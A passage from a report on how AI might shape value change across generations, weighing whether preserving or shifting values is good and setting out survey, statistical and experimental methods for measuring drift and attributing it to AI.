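This case does very well by the survival standard. It resembles one of the remedies in *Our Big Oops*, which suggests that many insular groups with deep differences would restore variety but greatly reduce innovation. The result is mixed by the standard of fair influence. No company or government decides for everyone, but one generation of parents decides for forty generations of descendants, as Lewis feared, though only within a congregation.

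The process standard gives the clearest objection, because the children never get to choose their faith freely, even if their parents did. Endorsement is less useful than it seems. Shlegeris doubts his friends' assumption that such communities would open up if their members thought carefully and had all the evidence, because many people care more about their faith than about believing whatever they would believe if better informed. Telling them that they would give up their faith on reflection may only persuade them to avoid reflecting. An outsider who insists on reflection is also applying a value that these believers don't share.

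Perfect copying may be harder than the scenario suggests. The German study found that even twins raised together often differ in their values, and shutting out the internet wouldn't change that. But AI could still keep rebellious children from finding anyone who agreed with them. A modest safeguard would be to let parents teach what they like but guarantee that older children can talk privately with outsiders and leave without losing everything, though few might leave.

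### When less drift is a loss

If AI had perfectly copied the values people held in the year 1500, it would have preserved the belief that some people may own others. Many of the changes people now admire began when children did not accept what their parents taught. Some of these changes dropped a rule rather than adding one, and philosophers count it as progress when people stop condemning something that was never wrong, as when parents stop treating every question from a child as insolence. Copying values very faithfully would preserve a community's mistakes along with its wisdom, and could lock the community into those mistakes before anyone had found them.

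People can easily overrate this argument because they judge the past by the values they ended up with. If values had changed at random, people 20 generations ago would still, on average, have been about 4.5 times as far from today's values as people one generation ago, since the typical distance grows with the square root of time. History would seem to be moving toward our values even if it had no direction. The fact that earlier values look worse than ours is therefore weak evidence of progress.

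Stronger evidence would come from reasons that people on the losing side already had some grounds to accept. Lewis, who disliked wholesale attacks on tradition, thought a legitimate reformer shows that a rule conflicts with something its defenders consider more fundamental. Many opponents of slavery did this when they appealed to a religion they shared with slaveholders. They also drew attention to what enslaved people suffered and said, which slaveholders had motives to ignore. A decline in how much people value obedience might be legitimate for similar reasons if parents had listened to children harmed by strict discipline, but not merely because a chatbot had made independence sound more modern.

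Nobody knows which present values later generations will rightly reject, but the case for leaving room for change doesn't depend on knowing. John Stuart Mill argued that because people have often been wrong about what is right, they should protect the freedom to discover further mistakes. AI could support that freedom. If a girl asks an AI tutor whether she must always obey her father, it could explain why her family values obedience, give the best objections, and encourage her to discuss both with him. More children might then disagree with their parents, and values would drift faster, but the children would have had a real part in deciding which values to keep.

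## How value drift, and AI's part in it, could be measured

A claim that AI is changing young people's values can be tested only if it specifies whose values changed, which instrument measured them, what the baseline was, how long the change took, and what would have happened without AI. One such claim might be that in 2036, Estonians aged 18 to 24 will rate self-direction 0.1 standard deviations higher, relative to their other values, than Estonians of that age did in 2022, and that at least half of the rise would not have happened without AI tutors. Two surveys could measure the rise, but estimating AI's share of it requires a comparison with similar people who had less exposure to AI, which is much harder to find.

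The example is about young adults because Vaisey and Kiley found that most answers from older adults return to a baseline. The survey also shouldn't question people right after a chat, because the shift in priorities that Rahman and colleagues measured had disappeared by the next task.

### Average, spread and distance

Let *M* be a population's average score on a value and *σ* its standard deviation, with 0 marking the earlier survey and 1 the later one. Then

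shift in the average = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *σ*₀

change in spread = *σ*₁ / *σ*₀ − 1.

If the average rating of independence rises from 4.0 to 4.2 while the standard deviation falls from 1.0 to 0.9, the average has moved by 0.2 of the original standard deviation and the spread has shrunk by 10 percent. An AI that gave everyone the same advice might cause both changes, while one that flattered each user might widen the spread without moving the average.

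Neither number shows whether groups are growing apart. For that, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, borrowed the fixation index from genetics, treating survey questions like places in the genome and answers like gene variants. For one question the index is

*F* = (*H*ₐ − *H*ₛ) / *H*ₐ,

where *H*ₐ is the chance that two people picked from all the groups together give different answers, and *H*ₛ is the same chance for two people from one group. It is 0 when the groups answer alike, and 1 when everyone agrees with their own group and nobody agrees with the other. For scores on a scale, *F* is the variance between groups divided by the total variance. The change in distance is *F*₁ − *F*₀, and averaging over many questions gives an overall figure.

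The World Values Survey, which has been conducted in more than 100 countries since 1981, includes a question about which qualities children should learn. Two countries' answers on obedience show that the average alone isn't enough to measure value drift.

| | First survey | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| Australians who named obedience | 39% | 18% |
| Pakistanis who named obedience | 32% | 49% |
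| Average of the two countries | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Distance between them, *F* | 0.005 | 0.11 |

In the latest surveys, two people picked at random from both countries combined would differ 44.6 percent of the time, and two from the same country would differ 39.8 percent of the time, which gives the distance of 0.11. The average hardly moved, but the distance grew about twentyfold. Australians also came to agree with one another more. Two picked at random would have differed 48 percent of the time in the first survey and 30 percent in the latest.

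Muthukrishna's team used *F* to calculate distances between 80 countries from surveys between 2005 and 2014. The United States is 0.026 from Canada, 0.150 from China and 0.234 from Egypt. Regions within India differ by 0.11 on average, and regions within the United States by 0.01. Unlike older measures, *F* uses the whole distribution of answers. For example, Brazil and Turkey have nearly the same score on a well-known index of individualism (38 and 37), although Brazilians disagree with one another much more than Turks do.

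The method has drawbacks for tracking drift. Because some cultures favor extreme answers, the researchers merged "very important" with "rather important", so a generation that moved from one to the other would appear not to have changed. Small samples also make identical groups look different. Two identical regions with 100 respondents each would typically score about 0.005, about half the American score of 0.01. The paper also prints another version of the formula that gives twice the score for two groups of equal size, so scores are comparable only if the same formula produced them.

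### What each instrument records

| Instrument | What it records | Main advantage | Main weakness for measuring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's questionnaires | How much people resemble someone who holds a value | Cover priorities directly | Wording changes break the series |
| World Values Survey | A mixture of values, attitudes and beliefs | Four decades of data | Few questions make people choose between values |
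| Behavior | What people do when it costs them something | Hard for AI to fill in | The same act can have many motives |
| Text | What people write about | Cheap, frequent, and available for the past | Writers are unusual, and AI may edit them |

Many questions in the World Values Survey measure attitudes, such as whether respondents think divorce is justifiable. The survey's list of qualities to encourage in children is more useful for measuring values, because respondents may pick no more than five, so a mother who picks obedience has to leave out another quality.

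The European Social Survey, the best European record of value priorities, included a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire from its first round in 2002 until the 2025–26 round, when a 20-item version replaced it. People now fill in the questionnaire online or on paper instead of answering an interviewer. The new items are shorter, gender-neutral and closer to Schwartz's revised theory, but scores from the two versions can't be compared directly. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025), who describe the change in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, expect the ranking of values to stay much the same, though nobody can check this until the data arrive.

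The timing is unfortunate, and the loss is greater for obedience than the change of format suggests. The old item on conformity described someone who thinks people should do as they are told. Its replacement describes someone who never breaks rules or regulations, and a second new item is about never making other people angry. A girl who ignores her father but never crosses on a red light would score low on the old item's first sentence and high on the new item. If the next round shows a jump in conformity, the new wording will be the first explanation to check. Giving each version to a random half of one sample would show how large a jump the wording causes.

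Muthukrishna and colleagues tested whether survey distances predict behavior by comparing them with blood donation, the return of lost wallets, and unpaid parking tickets among United Nations diplomats in New York, who were immune from the fines. The number of unpaid tickets per diplomat ranged from none to 249 by country. No comparable record exists for obedience. A child's bedtime, for example, might reflect how much the parents value obedience, or only the school bus schedule.

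Text is the easiest source to collect but the hardest to interpret. Falling variety in chat logs, for example, doesn't necessarily mean that people care about fewer things. If researchers use a language model to score the texts for values, they need to use the same model for every year, because an update to the model would look like a change in the population's values.

### When the same question means different things

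Suppose a grandmother and her granddaughter value obedience equally, but the word reminds the grandmother of good manners and the granddaughter of dog training. The granddaughter will give it a lower rating. Researchers write an answer as

answer = *τ* + *λ* × value + error,

where *λ* is how strongly the answer responds to the value, and *τ* is where answers start before the value has any effect. Let both women have a true value of 4, with *λ* at 0.8. If *τ* is 0.8 for the grandmother and 0.6 for her granddaughter, they will typically answer 4.0 and 3.8, and a survey would report a decline that never happened.

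A questionnaire has measurement invariance when it works the same way in the groups being compared. The weakest form, configural invariance, requires only that the same items belong to the same values in each group. Metric invariance also requires equal item loadings (*λ*), which lets researchers compare how values relate to one another. Most claims about drift compare averages, which requires scalar invariance, where the item intercepts (*τ*) are equal too.

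European data often don't meet this standard. *Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries* covers 374,565 people who answered the old questionnaire between 2002 and 2024. Schwartz's model fitted the data as a whole, but its fit tended to get worse over time, and only 17 of the 35 countries that took part more than once had even metric invariance over time. In the other 18, a change in the average rating of conformity could partly be a change in what the questions mean.

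Comparisons between age groups have similar problems. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, the four higher-order values had the same structure for younger and older people but different intercepts, so people who held a value equally strongly could rate it differently depending on their age. *Individual values and spirituality and their meaning for affective well-being* found that, among very old people in Germany, self-direction grouped with tradition and benevolence, and self-enhancement and self-transcendence, which should be opposites, were positively correlated (0.69). Perhaps independence means something different at 85, when it includes washing and dressing without help. Part of the correlation may come from people who rate everything highly.

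Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018) showed that a widely used index of support for personal freedom, built from the World Values Survey, isn't invariant across countries. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) replied that such failures arise arithmetically when groups with very different averages are compared on scales that have a top and a bottom. If nearly all Swedes choose the highest answer to a question, their answers can't vary much or correlate strongly with anything, and the test result is taken as a difference in meaning. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues consider several of the arguments in that reply conceptually and statistically wrong.

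Researchers studying drift should treat a failed test as a reason to look closer. Asking people what they had in mind is slow but works. When Sommer and colleagues tried the new questionnaire on 21 people in Germany, Ukrainian refugees asked whether to answer as they had been before the war or as they were at the time, so the survey team added the word "now" to the introduction. Researchers could also give both generations the same description of a family and ask how strict the family is. If the granddaughter calls strict what her grandmother calls normal, they are using the scale differently.

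### AI in the answers

A newer problem is that survey answers may come partly or entirely from AI. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who get help from a language model, AI agents that complete a survey after somebody gives them the link, and agents that join a survey panel and keep up a false identity without human involvement. They argue that critics have shown that agents can complete a survey, but not that they can pass the checks that panels run over time. One of the researchers works for the survey company Prolific, and another used to advise it.

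Few online survey responses seem to come from AI agents so far. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16 percent of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were so poor that they probably came from older, scripted bots. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, and the political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outsiders can't test it. The detector caught all 125 surveys completed by five known AI systems, but that doesn't show how well it would catch an agent designed to evade it.

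Participants who ask AI for help with their answers may be a bigger problem. On one popular research platform, 34 percent of participants said they had used a language model to answer open-ended questions. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), 29.6 percent of people asked how drone operators should treat their data wanted it deleted, but only 11.1 percent of AI-written answers mentioned deletion. The AI-written answers covered more themes (a median of four, compared with one for people's answers) but were more similar to one another. A researcher who didn't know about the AI would conclude that people had become less worried, more thorough and more alike.

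Even a small share of AI-written responses matters when the true change in values is small. Suppose 60 percent of people put independence first, but an AI does so in 90 percent of the responses it writes. The survey's figure would be 0.3 percentage points too high if AI wrote 1 percent of the responses, and 4.8 points too high if it wrote 16 percent. Interviewing people in person prevents most of this, but it is expensive, and the European Social Survey is moving away from it. That survey still chooses its participants at random, so a bot can't simply sign up.

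### How fast values moved before chatbots

The World Values Survey's records up to 2022 are a baseline almost free of chatbot influence, since ChatGPT was released only that November. Large changes were normal even then. The share of Australians who named obedience as something children should learn fell by 21 points over at most about four decades, or at least half a point a year. In Hong Kong, the share who named responsibility rose from 19 to 52 percent between 2000 and 2021, or about 1.6 points a year.

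Countries also moved apart. Answers to 27 of the 40 questions asked in every round became more varied across 76 countries. The spread between countries grew by 42 percent for children's obedience and by 141 percent for whether homosexuality is justifiable. Rich Western countries moved toward personal freedom, while averages in Asia and Africa stayed fairly stable. Neighboring countries, however, became more alike. Growing rich didn't have the same effect everywhere. Hong Kong and Canada had similar incomes in 2000 and again in 2020, yet the gap between them on homosexuality widened by half.

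Most of the divergence came early. Among 33 countries with data for three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s. If chatbots pull everyone toward the same answers, distances between countries should start to shrink, which would reverse the earlier trend. Distances that merely stop growing would be weak evidence of an AI effect, because the divergence was already slowing before chatbots existed.

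### Age, period and cohort

A survey that finds young people more independent than their elders leaves open whether they will stay that way. Age effects come from getting older, period effects from events that touch everyone, and cohort effects from having been born at a particular time. Consider some invented scores for independence, in standard deviations:

| | 2016 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Age 20 | 0 | +0.3 |
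| Age 40 | −0.3 | 0 |

Perhaps each generation values independence more than the last and keeps its ranking for life. Or perhaps no generation differs from any other, people lose 0.3 points between 20 and 40, and the whole society gains 0.3 points over the same twenty years. Both accounts fit every number in the table, and larger samples wouldn't help. Write the score as

*a* × age + *p* × year + *c* × birth year.

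Because the year always equals age plus birth year, adding any amount *k* to both *a* and *c* and subtracting it from *p* leaves the predictions unchanged.

Researchers therefore have to make an assumption, such as that people stop changing with age after a certain point. This assumption is hardest to defend for the values most relevant to this report. In *Between Past and Present*, Mockaitis, Kumpikaitė-Valiūnienė and colleagues (2025) studied 11,199 Lithuanians surveyed between 2010 and 2020. They found age and period effects on self-enhancement and self-transcendence. They found age, period and cohort effects on openness to change, which includes independence, and on conservation, which includes obedience.

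Comparing people of the same age in different years at least removes the effect of age, but only if the ages match closely. *Normative value change across the human life cycle*, which used data from 26 European countries, found that most cohorts came to care more about others, relative to their own success, between late adolescence and young adulthood. If researchers compared 17-year-olds who use AI with 25-year-olds who grew up without it, they could mistake a normal part of growing up for an effect of AI.

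Sudden changes are easier to separate than steady ones, because the trick with *k* works only for straight-line trends. If scores had been level for decades and then jumped among people born after 2010, while older people's scores stayed the same, aging would be a poor explanation. AI spread quickly enough that it could have caused such a break. But smartphones also spread quickly, and the pandemic closed schools for some of the same children, so the break alone would not show that AI was the cause.

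### How long detection would take

Suppose that people who grow up with AI differ from earlier cohorts by 0.3 standard deviations, and that 1.7 percent of adults are newcomers each year. The average among all adults then moves by

0.3 × 0.017 ≈ 0.005

standard deviations a year. Two surveys of *n* people each have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about

2.8 × √(2/*n*),

using the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. With 1,500 people in each survey, that is 0.10 standard deviations, and the population would need about 20 years to move that far. A survey every year would bring the wait down to about 13 years. National samples are usually less informative than the same number of people picked completely at random, because interviewers work in clusters of addresses. If 1,500 interviews are worth 1,000, the wait between two surveys grows to about 25 years.

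Comparing cohorts directly is far quicker. By the same formula, solved for sample size, detecting a difference of 0.3 takes only about 175 people in each group. A survey of 1,500 adults already contains roughly that many aged 18 to 24, so surveys taken before 2022 can serve as the baseline. Researchers then only have to wait for children who grew up with AI to reach 18. But detecting half that difference takes four times as many people, or about 700 in each group.

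These figures are for detecting a change, which would be hard to distinguish from other trends and from errors in the survey data. When about 60 percent of people put independence first, 0.005 standard deviations is about 0.2 percentage points. Australians' views on obedience changed more than twice as fast without any influence from chatbots, and if AI wrote 1 percent of survey responses, that could create a false shift as large as a year and a half of the effect.

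### Telling AI's effect from everything else

**Randomized access.** The cleanest design is to choose by lottery which schools get AI tutors, so that only chance determines which group a school is in. However, some students in the other schools will use AI anyway, which makes the effect harder to detect. If 80 percent of students in the chosen schools use AI regularly and 40 percent in the others do, a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations shrinks to a measured difference of 0.12. Detecting that takes about 1,100 students in each group. Students in the same school also tend to resemble each other. With 100 students per school, even a correlation of 0.02 between schoolmates triples the number needed to about 3,300 students, or 33 schools, in each group. Such a trial is feasible, but it can test a year or two of exposure at most, because no lottery will keep children away from AI for a whole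 childhood.

**Staggered adoption.** Where schools adopt AI in different years, researchers can compare how their students' values change, as Cantoni and colleagues did with new textbooks in China. This method works over longer periods and in ordinary schools, but it assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have changed equally. Schools with keen teachers and ambitious parents probably adopt first, and their students may already have been coming to value independence more. To detect this, surveys would have to begin several years before adoption.

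New York City's ban on AI in schools doesn't cover high schools, and nearby districts have other rules, so researchers could compare how values change among students with and without a ban. I doubt this will reveal much. Children can keep using AI at home, so a ban may hardly reduce their total use, in which case it can't change their values much even if AI's influence is strong. Any such study should first measure how far the ban reduced total use. A district may also ban AI because its parents are already unusually worried about what children learn from it, so differences between districts may not come from the ban.

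Researchers could compare the values of siblings who grew up before and after chatbots became common. A girl born in 2012 and her brother born in 2004 share parents, a home and many genes, but only she had a chatbot at 11. However, she is also younger, had a different place in the family and grew up in different years. A larger gap in values in families where the younger child used AI a lot would be stronger evidence that AI had an effect, though those families may differ in other ways. Comparing twins removes the age difference, but if only one twin talks to a chatbot every night, loneliness or a quarrel may explain both the habit and the twin's values. A twin study also wouldn't need many fewer participants. Same-sex fraternal twins in the German study had a correlation of 0.22 on conformity, so a study would need about 136 pairs (272 people) instead of two groups of 175 (350 people).

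Lotteries and staggered adoption are the designs I would trust most. A lottery can show whether AI tutors change values, while staggered adoption is better suited to showing whether the change lasts ten years. Neither design can detect an effect that reaches every school at the same time, such as an update to a chatbot they all use. Researchers would need to compare countries to measure such effects.

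### Chance as a null model

Before looking for a cause, researchers can ask how much change random copying would produce without one. With *k* randomly chosen role models, the share *p* of people holding a value typically moves by

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*)

in a generation. Turning this around gives the number of role models that would make an observed change unremarkable. If independence moves from 60 to 63 percent in a generation, *k* is about 270. A country's children learn from millions of adults, so chance in whom they copied is a poor explanation, unless a few hundred people or fewer really were the source of most of what they learned.

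The same reasoning applies to the distance between populations, because populations that copy separately drift apart even when nothing pushes them. For chance alone to explain how far Australia and Pakistan diverged on obedience, the children in each country would have had to copy only about eight people. This rules out random drift about as firmly as anything can be ruled out in this subject.

Survey error looks like random drift, so researchers have to subtract it before they can measure drift. Sampling error alone makes two surveys of 1,500 people differ by as much as two successive generations would if the younger had copied its values from 750 role models. Researchers using surveys of that size therefore can't distinguish drift with 5,000 role models from drift with 5 million. Random drift has no consistent direction, so it should push some values up and others down. If the answers to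 30 related questions all move toward valuing independence, that is evidence against chance, but weaker evidence than 30 separate coin tosses all landing the same way, because people who change their answer to one question tend to change their answers to the others.

Rejecting chance doesn't point to AI. A new curriculum, richer parents and a popular television series would all fail the same test.

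### Simulated societies

Researchers can't rerun history without chatbots, but they can try to simulate it by having language models play thousands of people with known values, letting them talk, and seeing what changes. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, tested whether the simulated people hold the values they are supposed to hold to begin with. For each of about 1,200 respondents to the World Values Survey, they gave a model the person's background and values, along with a randomly chosen style of conversation. The values were positions on two scales, from traditional to secular and from survival (security first) to self-expression. The simulated people then had nearly 3,900 conversations about subjects such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers, and kept summaries of what had happened to them.

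Another model judged which values each agent expressed. Under the strict standard, an agent had to lean clearly toward its assigned values.

| Model | Showed assigned values in first two conversations | Changed later | Showed assigned values when given no background details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 68.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 39% |

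Most agents failed to match their assigned values at the start, before any drift could begin. The low figures for later change don't show that agents kept those values, because an agent that never matched them but didn't change afterwards counts as stable. In a smaller test with 82 agents, removing details such as age, country and religion helped two of the models considerably. Those details seem to have prompted the models to act out stereotypes, but they are the reason for simulating particular people. Agents told to be persuasive were also more likely to abandon their values.

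The errors didn't cancel out across the population. People who were moderate on both scales fell from 19.8 percent of the original sample to between 6.6 and 13 percent of the final one. The group that was both traditional and survival-minded grew from 10.3 percent to between 18.4 and 39.2 percent. Someone who took this for a forecast would expect a large shift toward security and obedience, but the models produced that entire shift.

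The judge may have caused some of the failure. A farmer arguing about water prices will sound preoccupied with survival whatever his values are. Atif and colleagues compared the style of the simulated conversations with that of real ones, but they didn't test what values a judge would read into the real ones. They treat their percentages as approximate for a related reason. Better models are also available now. Still, anyone who simulates value drift should first show that the agents start with the right values, which few simulations of opinion do.

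Another approach is to forecast a group's next survey answers from its past ones. In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) divided respondents in China and the United States into 51 groups by sex, age, education and income, such as middle-aged American women with higher education and medium incomes. They trained language models to predict each group's answers to the World Values Survey from its answers in the previous round. A second version also used major news events from the years between rounds. The best results were about a third better than those of models without this help. American groups changed more than Chinese ones, and younger groups responded more to events.

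The method could one day supply the missing comparison. A model trained only on data from before 2022 could predict what 20-year-olds would have valued in 2030, and the gap between that prediction and their real answers would put a limit on AI's effect. For now the method is too coarse, because it records only the answer most members of a group chose. It would show no change if support for obedience fell from 90 to 55 percent, but a reversal if it fell from 51 to 49. The forecasts would also have to be more accurate than simply guessing that every group repeats its last answer, which is hard when values move by half a point a year. The gap would also include the effects of everything else that was new after 2022, from wars to house prices, so researchers would still need a lottery or a staggered rollout to find AI's share.
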